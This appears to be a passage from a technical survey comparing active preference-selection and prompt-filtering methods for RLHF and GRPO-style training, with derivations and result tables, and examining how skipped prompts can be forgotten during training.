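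This protection was not reliable. Of the 27 combinations, six had an average loss of more than 9 points with random selection, and three did with active selection. Two of those three were also among the six. In the third, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. With only three seeds per combination, a single collapsed run can determine the result of such a comparison.

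### Experiments that found a large advantage

Das and colleagues tested APO on GPT-2, with a sentiment classifier in place of human raters. A reward model trained on 5% of the comparisons, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. They also trained two policies, one using a reward model trained on 10% of the comparisons, chosen by APO, and the other using a reward model trained on a random 40%. The APO policy won about 60% of the time.

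They found the same win rate with Gemma-2B on dialogues, where another reward model served as the rater. But they had built that training pool to show the value of careful selection, and 4,500 of its 8,000 comparisons were between responses of nearly equal quality. Random selection would do better in a pool with fewer such comparisons.

Lin and colleagues tested their method on summarization and long-form question answering, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, they drew 1,000 prompts at random, generated three responses to each and selected 50 of the 3,000 possible pairs for labeling. Their method generally achieved a higher average reward than random selection, though the difference sometimes disappeared by the last round. APO's results were inconsistent, but in this comparison it used responses from the starting model, while their method used new responses generated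 in each round.

The study also tested the method on which Oh and colleagues based theirs, and that method did worse than random selection on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues think that selecting pairs with a large difference in implied reward is useful at first, when the model often ranks the responses in the wrong order, but that it later selects mostly pairs the model already ranks correctly. The two studies therefore agree about this method, but Oh and colleagues' negative result may not extend to other methods.

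*ActiveUltraFeedback*, by contrast, got its best results from pairs of responses with large differences in predicted quality. For each prompt, the pipeline chose two responses from a pool written by 30 different models, and a large language model labeled the pair. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the results with DPO. Their two new methods, which pair a probably strong response with a probably weak one, raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.127 and 0.120, compared with 0.046 for random selection. With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, the new methods did better than random selection with 60,000.

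Choosing the most uncertain pair raised the average by only 0.016, less than random selection did. The researchers argue that a large difference in quality gives DPO a cleaner signal than a small one. For training a separate reward model, the most uncertain pairs were about as good as random ones. A pair that reduces uncertainty about the reward is therefore not necessarily good for training the policy. The variety of the pool may explain why large differences worked better here than in the study by Oh and colleagues, where one policy wrote all the responses.

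Asghari and colleagues expect the largest savings, extrapolating from their results to a potential 1,000-fold gain in data efficiency over RLHF with labels collected in advance. This figure combines two changes, choosing informative responses and updating the models as labels arrive, so it does not measure the benefit of selection alone. They leave the choice of prompts to future work.

### Selection with biased raters

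Most of the experiments with large gains used models in place of human raters. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* that active selection can amplify the errors of such judges. Suppose a judge overrates long answers by 10 percentage points on coding prompts and underrates them by 10 points on chat prompts. These errors cancel on average in a pool with equal numbers of both. If the selection rule takes 80% of its comparisons from coding, the judge overrates long answers by 6 points on average, and the reward model may learn to favor length.

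Their method estimates the judge's bias together with the human reward. It gives less priority to comparisons where bias and reward are hard to tell apart and more to those that affect the policy's choices. They tested it on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote. The tests covered 17 judges, 15 combinations of human and judge labels, and 15 random splits of the data.

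The main measure was policy regret, the loss from using the policy derived from the learned reward instead of one based on a reference model of human preferences. Average regret, in thousandths, was 4.88 for random selection, 2.45 for D-optimal design and 1.99 for the new method. Choosing comparisons with predictions close to 50% gave 13.42, much worse than random selection. However, the rewards learned with random selection and with the new method predicted actual human choices about equally well, with accuracies of 58.2% and 58.3%.

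### Results by group

Das and colleagues' theorem concerns the worst prompt, but their experiments report averages, as do nearly all the others. The studies measured the following:

| Study | What the active method chose | What the study measured | Breakdown of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Comparisons | Reward-model accuracy | Average only |
| Das and colleagues | Prompts with response pairs | Reward-model accuracy, reward, win rate | Average only |
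| Lin and colleagues | Prompts with response pairs | Reward on 100 prompts | Average only |
| Asghari and colleagues | Response pairs | Overall performance | Average only |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Response pairs | Benchmark scores | By benchmark |
| Oh and colleagues | Prompts and response pairs | Win rate, benchmark accuracy | Average only |
| Du and colleagues | Comparisons | Policy regret, prediction of human choices | Average only |

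*ActiveUltraFeedback* uses separate benchmarks for skills such as mathematics and following instructions, but does not separate common and rare kinds of prompts in the training pool. A selection rule that improved performance on ordinary requests but worsened it on requests in Welsh could therefore look like an improvement in any of these studies. Selecting for high entropy, as Oh and colleagues do, could for example skip prompts on which the policy keeps giving the same wrong answer.

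*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) compares active and passive sampling by group, but its groups are made up of users, not prompts. The setting is a single prompt with m possible responses. Each user makes one comparison, and the policy can respond differently to members of different groups. Passive sampling shows the user a random pair of responses. Active sampling draws one response from the current policy and the other at random from the rest.

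They measure distortion, which is the average benefit a group would get from its best fixed mix of responses divided by the benefit it gets from the learned policy. A value of 1 means the policy does as well as that mix. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, a policy that varied by group had an average worst-group distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for an existing method that gives everyone the same mix.

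In their theory, active sampling gives rare groups no special advantage. For a group that makes up a share p of users, the error bound after T comparisons is roughly proportional to

√(R/(Tp)),

where R is m − 1 for active sampling and m(m − 1)/2 for passive sampling. With six responses, R falls from 15 to 5, so active sampling needs a third as many comparisons for the same bound. But this saving is the same for every group. A group with 1% of the users still needs 100 times as many comparisons in total as the whole population does, because the method chooses which responses to show and not which users to ask.

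## Choosing which prompts the policy is trained on

The developer has to choose the prompts for the policy update whether the reward comes from a learned reward model or an automatic check. Most studies of this choice train on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant.

### Why identical rewards give no gradient

For each prompt x, GRPO generates a group of G rollouts, often eight, and scores them. The advantage of rollout i is

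Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s,

where rᵢ is its reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one of eight rollouts is correct, r̄ is 0.125 and s is 0.33, so the correct rollout has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. GRPO also clips the update, which limits how far one batch can change the probability of a token, and it often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

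If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. With G rollouts and a success rate of m, the chance of a mixed group, one with both correct and wrong rollouts, is

1 − mᴳ − (1 − m)ᴳ.

For G = 8 this gives:

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group | Average visits per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 57% | 1.8 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 8% | 13 |
| 0.999 or 0.001 | 0.8% | 125 |

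A policy may sometimes solve and sometimes fail a prompt that shows zero variance in a small sample of rollouts. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested a small math model partway through RL. With four rollouts per prompt, 35.3% of the prompts had only correct rollouts, but with 256, only 10.2% did. Before RL, the same model solved 26.5% of the problems in one attempt and 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts.

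### Uniform success and uniform failure

The formula gives the same value for m and 1 − m, which matters when the reward measures good behavior instead of correct answers. Suppose the reward is 1 if the policy declines a harmful request and 0 if it complies. In one region the policy declines 99.9% of the time, and in another it complies 99.9% of the time. Both regions produce a mixed group in 0.8% of visits, although only the second needs training. The average reward would distinguish them, since it is close to 1 in the first region and close to 0 in the second, but a count of zero-variance prompts would not.

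Larger groups only partly solve this problem. They give a more accurate estimate of the success rate's gradient, but that gradient is small when the success rate is near 0 or 1. For example, if the policy chooses a good answer over a bad one with probability m = σ(z), the gradient of m with respect to z is m(1 − m), which is 0.25 at m = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at m = 0.001 or 0.999.

Xiong and colleagues list a variant, N-GRPO, that adds the highest possible reward to each group as if one more rollout had earned it. A group of eight failures then has a mean reward of 1/9, and each failure gets an advantage of about −0.35. A group of eight successes still has zero variance and so provides no training signal. When every rollout fails, the policy receives a signal against those failures but no example of a better response.

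### Filtering after the rollouts

DAPO, a 2025 extension of GRPO, uses a filter called dynamic sampling to remove zero-variance prompts after rollout. Qu and colleagues describe the filter as keeping only groups of responses with differing rewards and drawing more prompts until the batch is full.

This may look like neglect of everything the policy always solves or always fails, but the filter takes away no reward signal that GRPO would have used. To see this, leave out the division by s, clipping and the averaging over response length for now. A group then contributes

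ĝ = (1/G) Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇log π(yᵢ | x),

and its expected value is (1 − 1/G)∇m(x), where ∇m(x) is the gradient of the success rate on that prompt. The factor 1 − 1/G appears because each reward is also part of the average subtracted from it. Now let q be the share of groups that are mixed. All other groups contribute exactly zero, so averaging over all prompts gives

E[ĝ] = q · E[ĝ | mixed].

On average, GRPO follows the reward gradient E[ĝ]. A batch of only mixed groups follows E[ĝ | mixed] = E[ĝ]/q, which has the same direction but is larger. If 40% of groups are mixed (q = 0.4), the expected gradient becomes 2.5 times as large. A full batch of mixed groups also gives a less noisy estimate, which is the filter's main benefit.

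Other parts of the algorithm complicate this result. DAPO averages its loss over tokens, so removing groups also changes how much each remaining token counts. Clipping affects later steps on the same batch, after the policy has changed. The penalty for leaving the reference model does not depend on the advantages, so in ordinary GRPO it still pulls the policy's answers toward the reference model on zero-variance prompts. When the filter discards a prompt, it removes that pull too, which may help or hurt depending on how well the reference model behaves on the prompt.

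Many developers omit the reference penalty altogether, which has risks. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPGD*, trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on science and math questions without it. Training with GRPO and two related algorithms collapsed partway through. Either a tighter limit on changes in token probabilities or a penalty for moving away from the previous policy prevented the collapse. These runs had no reference penalty on any prompt, so they do not show what happens when a filter removes the penalty only from the prompts it discards.

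*Kalman Meets Curriculum* (Zhu, Ren et al., 2026) found that DAPO's filter can require up to seven times as many rollouts as ordinary GRPO. But the filter also gives the developer a measured reward for every discarded prompt, and the developer can use these rewards to track success rates by region.

### How normalization changes the weight of a prompt

Dividing by s changes the direction of the expected gradient, because s differs from prompt to prompt. With right-or-wrong rewards, s = √(r̄(1 − r̄)). On average, ∇log π is ∇m/m for a correct rollout and −∇m/(1 − m) for a wrong one. Substituting these into the sum gives an expected contribution of w(m)∇m, with

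w(m) = E[√(r̄(1 − r̄))]/(m(1 − m)).

Without normalization, every prompt has the same weight, 1 − 1/G. With it, prompts near either end have a larger weight than those in the middle:

| Success rate | Weight with 8 rollouts | Weight with unlimited rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 1.41 | 5.0 |
| 0.999 or 0.001 | 1.42 | 15.8 |

The weights are relative to a prompt with a success rate of 0.5. With eight rollouts, they level off at about 1.4 near success rates of 0 and 1, because groups with a single success or a single failure have the smallest nonzero s and are scaled up the most. With unlimited rollouts, w(m) becomes 1/√(m(1 − m)), which is the derivative of 2 arcsin √m, so GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √m rather than the average success rate. Normalization therefore changes the objective even without a selection rule. DAPO's filter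 leaves the direction of this weighted gradient unchanged, for the same reason as before.

### Filtering on predictions

A pre-rollout filter relies on a prediction, so it can discard prompts that would have produced both correct and incorrect responses. The argument for DAPO's filter therefore doesn't apply to it.

*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small text encoder alongside the policy to predict each prompt's success rate from its wording. After 100 steps without filtering, it keeps only prompts with a predicted success rate between 0.2 and 0.8. The paper notes that a discarded prompt might still have had nonzero reward variance. Even if the prediction is right, a prompt just below 0.2 would produce a group with both successes and failures 83% of the time, and a prompt at 0.1 would do so 57% of the time. The filter removes the gradient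 from these groups, which shifts the expected update toward prompts of medium difficulty.

The encoder learns from the rollouts that training produces, so after the first 100 steps it gets feedback only on prompts it has let through. If it wrongly predicts 5% for all Welsh requests, training will produce no Welsh rollouts to correct it, much as the learner in the four-group example never queried B. Feedback on similar prompts could still correct it, because it predicts from the text instead of keeping a separate estimate for each prompt.

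Predictions can also become outdated. In *Train at the Moving Edge*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that prompts chosen from records of an earlier stretch of training gave smaller gradients than prompts chosen by measurements on the current policy. A large fraction of prompts also moved between high, low and zero usefulness between steps 500 and 1,000.

HIVE selects prompts in two stages. The first gives each prompt a score that shrinks with each consecutive zero-variance result. With a starting factor of 0.5, three such results reduce the score to 0.125, and it never falls below 0.01. HIVE combines this score with the entropy of earlier responses, a measure of how unpredictable they were, to get the probability of keeping the prompt as a candidate. The second stage uses the current policy to measure how unpredictable the text of each candidate prompt is, and discards candidates below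 the median.

The second stage can cancel the sampling floor that the lower limit of 0.01 seems to provide. A prompt with very predictable wording may fall below the median every time it becomes a candidate, and so never be selected. The same stage may favor some rare regions. For example, a model trained mostly on English would probably find Welsh text harder to predict, so Welsh requests would pass more often than English ones.

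Permanent removal is the most drastic response to a mastered prompt, meaning one whose sampled rollouts were all correct when last checked. *ReNCE* uses a looser threshold of 80%, so seven correct answers out of eight are enough for removal. A prompt that the policy still fails 30% of the time passes this threshold by luck in about 26% of checks.

Another problem is that the printed algorithm computes the success ratio as the share of rollouts with the highest reward in their group. If all eight rollouts fail with the same reward, they all tie for the highest, the ratio is 1, and the algorithm marks the prompt as mastered. This seems unintended, since the text says that prompts that are too hard at one stage may return later. But a developer who implemented the rule as printed would also permanently remove prompts on which the policy always misbehaves.

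### Estimating success rates as a bandit problem

Qu and colleagues treat each prompt as an arm of a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Their method, MoPPS, represents its belief about a prompt's success rate by a Beta(α, β) distribution, in which α and β act as counts of successes and failures. Each training step works as follows:

1. MoPPS draws a random set of candidate prompts.
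2. For each candidate, it draws a success rate at random from the prompt's Beta distribution.
3. It trains on the prompts whose drawn rates are closest to a target, usually 0.5.
4. It adds the new successes and failures to α and β for those prompts, after shrinking the old counts toward their starting values by a factor λ.

The random draw in the second step gives prompts with uncertain success rates a chance of being selected. A new prompt starts at Beta(1, 1), so all success rates are equally likely. After eight correct rollouts it has Beta(9, 1), and a draw lands between 0.4 and 0.6 about 1% of the time. After another eight correct rollouts, with λ = 0.5, that probability falls to 0.13%. Eight failures make a draw in this range just as unlikely as eight successes do, but the draws concentrate near 0 instead of 1.

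In the published algorithm, step 4 applies only to the prompts that MoPPS selected, so a skipped prompt keeps the same α and β however much the policy changes. Its chance of a draw near the target therefore stays at 1% or 0.13%, and it returns to training only if such a draw happens to occur. This chance is a kind of floor, but it depends on past results and is lowest for the prompts with the most consistent record.

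Qu and colleagues prove an error bound, but it is too loose to show whether the estimates are good enough. If the policy changes slowly and the prompt gets new rollouts at every step, their inequality bounds each error in terms of the previous one. But applying it repeatedly gives a bound that approaches a value of at least 0.5, which is very loose for a success rate between 0 and 1. Their measurements are more encouraging, with a rank correlation between predicted and observed success rates above 0.5 on several tasks. However, they computed this correlation on the selected batches, so it does not test predictions for prompts that MoPPS kept skipping.

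### Letting uncertainty grow on skipped prompts

Zhu and colleagues' method, KGPS, uses a Kalman filter, a standard way to track a quantity that changes between measurements. It tracks the log-odds of success, ψ = ln(m/(1 − m)), and represents its belief by a normal distribution with a mean and a variance P. Before each step, it increases the variance for every prompt in the pool:

P ← P + γ‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖,

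where θₜ stands for the network's weights at step t and γ is a constant. The more the policy has changed, the less certain the old estimate becomes. If the method then selects the prompt, the new rollouts move the mean and reduce the variance. Otherwise the mean stays where it is and the variance keeps growing.

KGPS selects the prompts with the highest expected value of m(1 − m), which is 0.25 for a prompt known to have a success rate of 0.5. A skipped prompt with an estimated success rate of 99% scores 0.010 if the estimate is certain, 0.015 if P is 1, 0.033 if P is 4 and 0.048 if P is 9. The score rises because a wider distribution puts more probability on middling success rates. The same happens to a prompt with an estimated rate of 1%, so a region where the policy seems to fail consistently also comes back into consideration.

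In this example, the score peaks at about 0.053, when P is around 18, and then falls, because a very wide distribution puts most of its probability near 0 and 1. A prompt known to have a 94% success rate scores about the same as that peak. Zhu and colleagues expect the score to rise until KGPS selects the prompt, but here the neglected prompt returns only if the pool has too few higher-scoring prompts to fill a batch. This may well happen late in training, when the policy has learned most of the others.

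*Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPS, a method that estimates the probability that a prompt's rollouts are all correct, mixed, or all incorrect. DPS learns how prompts move between these three states and selects the prompts most likely to be mixed. While a prompt is skipped, DPS keeps applying the learned transition probabilities to its estimates and gradually moves those transition probabilities toward equal values. The prompt's estimated chance of being mixed therefore drifts toward one third, even if it was once fully solved or fully unsolved. DPS still selects prompts by rank, so the prompt returns when one third is high enough to make the batch.

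### Importance weights in the policy update

Applying importance weights to gradients instead of losses would keep the expected gradient unchanged if every prompt has a known, positive probability of being selected. HIVE and the filter by Zhao and colleagues pass the selected prompts to the ordinary GRPO update without these weights. The weights would not work for a rule that always takes the highest-scoring prompts, because the other prompts have zero probability of being selected.

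In *Cost-Aware Learning*, Mohri, Globerson and colleagues (2026) use importance weights when selecting rollouts that the policy has already generated, rather than when selecting prompts. Longer rollouts need more compute for their gradients, and rollouts with small advantages contribute little. They prove that the sampling probabilities that reach a target error with the least compute are proportional to Gᵢ/√cᵢ, where Gᵢ is the size of rollout i's gradient and cᵢ is the compute needed to calculate it. In practice they replace Gᵢ with |Aᵢ|, which correlates closely with it, and cᵢ with the number of tokens.

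If one rollout in a group of eight is correct, it is seven times as likely to enter the update as a wrong one of the same length. A rollout four times as long is half as likely to enter. Each selected rollout gets a weight of one divided by its selection probability, which restores the expected reward gradient.

A rollout from a zero-variance group has an advantage of zero, so it is never selected. Leaving these rollouts out doesn't change the reward gradient, but it again removes the reference-model penalty on their prompts. Mohri and colleagues also tested a version that draws 1% of the rollouts uniformly, so every rollout can be selected. A zero-advantage rollout is then selected rarely, with 100 times the weight it would have under uniform sampling. This keeps the penalty correct on average but makes it noisy. The weights correct only for this selection among rollouts, not for prompts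 that never reached the policy.

### Uneven weighting as the objective

Xiong and colleagues argue that the average success rate is the wrong objective because it counts an improvement the same on an easy prompt as on a hard one. Instead of restoring uniform weights, they propose maximizing the average of f(m(x)) for some function f, where m(x) is the success rate on prompt x. This multiplies each prompt's gradient by f′(m). With f(m) = log m, the weight is 1/m, so a prompt with a 1% success rate gets 50 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate. Raising a success rate from 0.1% to 1% then increases the objective as much as raising it from 10% to 100%.

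This weight is large where the policy almost always fails and close to 1 where it almost always succeeds, whereas GRPO's normalization treats the two extremes the same. If the reward measures good behavior, the objective concentrates on regions of consistent misbehavior. A developer can implement this objective with explicit weights or with more rollouts, but explicit weights alone do not help if every rollout fails.

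Reinforce-Ada therefore generates more rollouts for hard prompts. One version estimates each prompt's success rate m from past results, sets the number of rollouts in proportion to 1/√m, and applies the other factor of 1/√m as an explicit weight. Another keeps generating until it has enough correct rollouts, the first of which takes 1/m attempts on average. A balanced variant continues until it has enough correct and enough wrong ones. In the main experiments, it generated at most 32 rollouts per prompt and used four of them for the update.

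With up to 32 rollouts, a prompt with a success rate of 1% gives a mixed group about 28% of the time, compared with 8% for eight. In the earlier example where the policy solves 1% of Welsh requests and half of the others, the extra rollouts raise the Welsh share of mixed groups from about 0.08% to 0.28%. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance of a mixed group is still only 3%.

The balanced variant also adds a weighting that the paper does not derive. If the update uses equal numbers of correct and wrong rollouts but still subtracts the true success rate from the rewards, each prompt's gradient is multiplied by

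½[(1 − m)/m + m/(1 − m)].

This is 1 at m = 0.5 and about 4.6 at m = 0.1 or 0.9. Selecting rollouts for balance therefore gives extra weight to both hard and nearly solved prompts, before the developer applies any explicit weight.

Xiong and colleagues show that allocating rollouts to prompts in proportion to √((1 − m)/m) gives the least noisy estimate of the log objective's gradient. Each rollout then has weight 1/√(m(1 − m)), which matches GRPO's normalization when there are many rollouts per prompt. But ordinary GRPO generates the same number of rollouts for every prompt, so it does not optimize the log objective.

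Favoring hard prompts too strongly can leave too few rollouts for easier ones. This happened when Xiong and colleagues put the whole factor of 1/m into the number of rollouts. The average reward per rollout eventually fell, and they preferred the version that splits the factor.

### What the methods gained

The studies report accuracy on collections of math problems, and some add planning, geometry or tool use. The following results are averages over several math tests:

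| Method | Compared with | Cost | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoPPS (Qu and colleagues), 1.5B model | DAPO's filter | 75% fewer rollouts | 51.8%, against 52.0% |
| KGPS (Zhu and colleagues), 7B model | DAPO's filter | 83% fewer rollouts | 0.12 points higher |
| HIVE (Wu and colleagues), 7B model | DAPO's filter | 86 hours, against 198 | 59.7%, against 57.8% |
| Difficulty estimator (Zhao and colleagues), 1.5B model | DAPO | 530 GPU hours, against 905 | 39.4%, against 39.8% |
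| Weighted rollouts (Mohri and colleagues), 8B model | GRPO | 51% fewer update tokens to reach GRPO's best score on one test | 78.8%, against 78.5% |
| Balanced Reinforce-Ada (Xiong and colleagues), 1.5B model | GRPO with 4 rollouts | 2.8 times as long per step | 47.6%, against 45.3% |

Training with the pre-rollout filters thus reaches about the same accuracy as training with DAPO's filter, but uses much less compute. Mao and colleagues report the same pattern for DPS. ReNCE averaged 63.0% and DAPO 61.8%, but ReNCE also replaces GRPO's loss, so the difference can't be attributed to removing prompts alone.

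These tests are separate from the training pools, so they do not measure how the policy behaves on the prompts that a filter skipped. GSM8K offers some indirect evidence, because its grade-school problems resemble the easy prompts that filters tend to drop. Zhao and colleagues' filter reached 77.0% accuracy on it, compared with 75.6% for GRPO. With Mohri and colleagues' weighted rollouts, the 8B model scored 95.2%, compared with 96.0% for GRPO. Any loss of accuracy on easy math problems was therefore small in these runs.

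Xiong and colleagues tested the question more directly. They sampled about 5,000 training prompts and grouped them by how often the base model, the model before RL, had solved them in 16 attempts:

| Base model's success rate | Prompts | Base model | GRPO | DAPO | Balanced Reinforce-Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 984 | 0% | 34.1% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| Up to 20% | 3,082 | 8.9% | 46.4% | 46.5% | 48.3% |
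| 20% to 50% | 870 | 29.5% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 65.8% |
| Above 50% | 63 | 61.5% | 68.7% | 55.8% | 71.5% |

Reinforce-Ada did best in every group, including the prompts that the base model had never solved. On the easiest prompts, DAPO finished 5.7 points below the base model. Xiong and colleagues suggest that DAPO discarded these prompts too often. But GRPO gets no reward gradient from zero-variance groups either, and these runs had no reference-model penalty, so discarding those groups removed no training signal. DAPO's fuller batches may instead have changed the weights more at each step and worsened answers on prompts that no longer contributed to the gradient. The difference could also be chance, since there were only 63 of these prompts and the drop is equivalent to losing fewer than four.

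## What happens to behavior on prompts that stop being trained

After a prompt stops contributing to the gradient, the policy's answers to it can still change, because training on other prompts adjusts the same weights. To a first approximation, one update changes the success rate on a prompt x′ by

Δm(x′) ≈ η ∇m(x′) · g,

where η is the step size and g is the direction of the update, which comes from the prompts with mixed results. If ∇m(x′) and g point in similar directions, the policy gets better at x′ without training on it. If they point in roughly opposite directions, it gets worse.

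Such a decline is hard to see at first. If the success rate is m = σ(z) and updates on other prompts lower z by 2 every 100 steps, a success rate of 99.9% falls to 99.3% after 100 steps, 94.8% after 200 and 71.2% after 300. Eight rollouts would include at least one error only 6% of the time after 100 steps, but 93% of the time after 300.

### Transfer and interference between prompts

Training on one prompt tends to improve performance on related prompts. *POPE* (2026) reports that adding a closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on a hard one. When the easy problem was unrelated, the policy improved mainly on that problem and made little progress on the hard one.

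Interference can also damage abilities the policy already has. *ReSI-Math* (2026) describes training Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, on one problem at a time. Retraining on one problem raised success on that problem from 11 of 16 rollouts to all 16, but success on a family of problems the policy had mastered earlier fell from 64 of 64 rollouts to 23.

In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), researchers trained a small math model on a single geometry problem where it earned the reward by stating the right answer without reasoning. The model learned to skip reasoning on other problems too. Over 58 steps, its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

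In these two cases, the whole gradient came from a single problem, whereas an ordinary batch averages over many. But *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) finds a milder form of interference in ordinary RLVR, where learning some problems made correct solutions to others less likely, increasingly so as training went on. Average accuracy rose during training while pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 responses is correct, fell, so the policy became more reliable on some problems but could no longer solve others even occasionally.

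### Gains and losses under uniform sampling

Shen and colleagues studied this kind of loss in runs that drew prompts uniformly from a fixed dataset. They call it endogenous forgetting: the policy loses earlier abilities because its own progress changes the effective training distribution. Their formula for that distribution covers responses as well as prompts:

μₜ(x, y₁, …, y_G) ∝ ρ(x) · πₜ(y₁ | x) ⋯ πₜ(y_G | x) · 1[the rewards differ].

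The last factor is 1 for a mixed group and 0 otherwise. The factors πₜ(yᵢ | x) change as the policy changes, so training reinforces different solutions late in a run than early on, even for a prompt that is never dropped.

To separate learning from forgetting, they record the best success rate m*(x, t) that the policy has reached on each test prompt up to step t. Two averages over the test prompts then describe its progress:

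- Attained gain is the average of m*(x, t) − m(x, 0), the improvement from the start of training to the best point so far.
- Unrecovered loss is the average of m*(x, t) − m(x, t), the decline from that best point to the present.

The net change in accuracy is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss. Training Qwen3-8B-Base on math, for example, raised its average success rate from 23.7% to 34.4%. This net gain of 10.7 points was an attained gain of 28.2 points minus an unrecovered loss of 17.5 points, so losses canceled more than 60% of the gains.

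Measurement noise can inflate both quantities, because the best of several noisy measurements is usually too high. Suppose a prompt's true success rate stays at 50% and researchers measure it at ten checkpoints, with 160 responses each. The best of the ten would average about 56%, which looks like a loss of 6 points although nothing has changed. Shen and colleagues guard against this by using half of the responses to pick the best checkpoint and the other half to measure its success rate. On average, this method can understate the true loss but not overstate it.

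### The same solutions in a different order

Forgetting during RL could have many causes, such as noisy gradients or clipping. To isolate the effect of the changing distribution, Shen and colleagues saved every response with a positive advantage from a GRPO run. They then trained the starting model to imitate these responses, once in the order the run produced them and once in random order. Both times, they used the same settings and made a single pass over the data.

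For Qwen2.5-3B on math, the results were as follows:

| | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Attained gain | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| Unrecovered loss | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| Pass@1 | 23.2% | 26.0% |
| Pass@64 | 51.9% | 59.4% |

The model learned slightly more with the original order but forgot more than twice as much. Both differences were in the same direction in all six combinations of model and task, and the tasks also included logic puzzles and programming. The effect on final accuracy was less consistent, with the original order giving lower pass@1 in four of the six combinations and lower pass@64 in five.

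Since the two versions differ only in order, the order must cause the extra forgetting. But shuffling mixes both the prompts and the styles of solution, so the experiment does not show which matters more. Order also does not explain all of the forgetting, since even the shuffled version lost some coverage compared with the model before any training, when its pass@64 on math was 63.6%.

### Replaying past successes

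A developer cannot shuffle solutions that the policy has not yet produced, but can keep the old ones. Shen and colleagues stored successful responses during RL and added a small term to the objective that rewards the policy for keeping them probable. They replayed prompts with low recent success rates more often, and lowered a prompt's priority for a while after each replay. The table shows six of their eight comparisons, with all figures in percentage points:

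| Task and model | Unrecovered loss, GRPO → replay | Pass@1, GRPO → replay | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@64, GRPO → replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7 → 2.4 | 93.4 → 96.6 | 76.4 | 98.0 → 100.0 |
| Letter arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.2 → 1.7 | 31.8 → 58.6 | 22.4 | 31.8 → 59.4 |
| Math, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 → 3.4 | 23.1 → 25.5 | 63.6 | 54.0 → 62.7 |
| Math, Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.5 → 4.5 | 34.4 → 41.3 | 77.3 | 68.8 → 75.5 |
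| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 7.9 → 4.1 | 63.0 → 65.2 | 84.8 | 70.3 → 83.7 |
| Coding, Llama3.2-3B | 9.1 → 6.6 | 60.5 → 59.6 | 80.8 | 69.8 → 77.9 |

On math and coding, ordinary GRPO reduced pass@64 below its level before RL, and replay restored most of the difference. Replay also slowed learning somewhat. For Qwen3-8B-Base on math, the attained gain fell from 28.2 to 22.1 points, but the loss shrank by more than that. The comparison uses the same number of gradient steps, but not the same amount of data. In most settings, replay added stored solutions to the usual batch at each step, half as many as the new rollouts, so part of the benefit may come from extra training on correct answers.

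The letter arithmetic puzzles, where the model has to work out which digit each letter stands for, show how forgetting can stop learning. Ordinary GRPO made almost no progress after 150 steps. The policy no longer produced any correct answers to puzzles it had once solved, so the share of training prompts with a reward gradient dropped to nearly zero. By the end, pass@1 equaled pass@64, so the policy solved each test puzzle either essentially always or never.

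Yet the unrecovered loss in this run was only 0.2 points. When a prompt's success rate falls from 1% to zero, its loss rises by just one point, but the policy can no longer recover on that prompt without a stored solution. At 1%, a group of 16 rollouts still contains a correct one about 15% of the time, while at zero it never does. A developer who watches for neglect therefore needs to count the prompts that have fallen to zero as well as measure the average loss.

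### What a filter adds to this forgetting

This forgetting can happen without an explicit selection rule. DAPO's filter discards groups that already contribute nothing to GRPO's reward gradient, and one result suggests that keeping them would not have helped much. Shen and colleagues repeated the imitation experiment with solutions from all-correct groups included. With the original order, the unrecovered loss for Qwen2.5-3B on math was 8.1 points instead of 7.9, and across all six settings it changed by at most 1.4 points in either direction. Training on prompts when they were mastered therefore did not prevent later forgetting, but returning to old solutions did.

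A filter can still do harm by delaying the policy's recovery on a mastered prompt. Suppose the success rate on that prompt has slipped to 90%. Under uniform sampling with eight rollouts, 57% of visits to the prompt produce both correct and incorrect answers, and the resulting updates push the policy back toward correct ones. A pre-rollout filter that skips the prompt prevents these updates.

A stricter post-rollout filter has a similar effect. Besides permanently removing some prompts, *ReNCE* trains only on prompts where at least half of the rollouts are wrong. With eight rollouts, a prompt the policy solves 90% of the time passes this filter 0.5% of the time. A prompt it solves 70% of the time passes 19% of the time, compared with 94% under a filter that only requires mixed results. The policy must therefore get much worse at a prompt before training on it resumes. The method still scored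 better with this threshold than with the usual filter, so concentrating on harder prompts can improve average performance more than quickly retraining on prompts where the policy has gotten worse.

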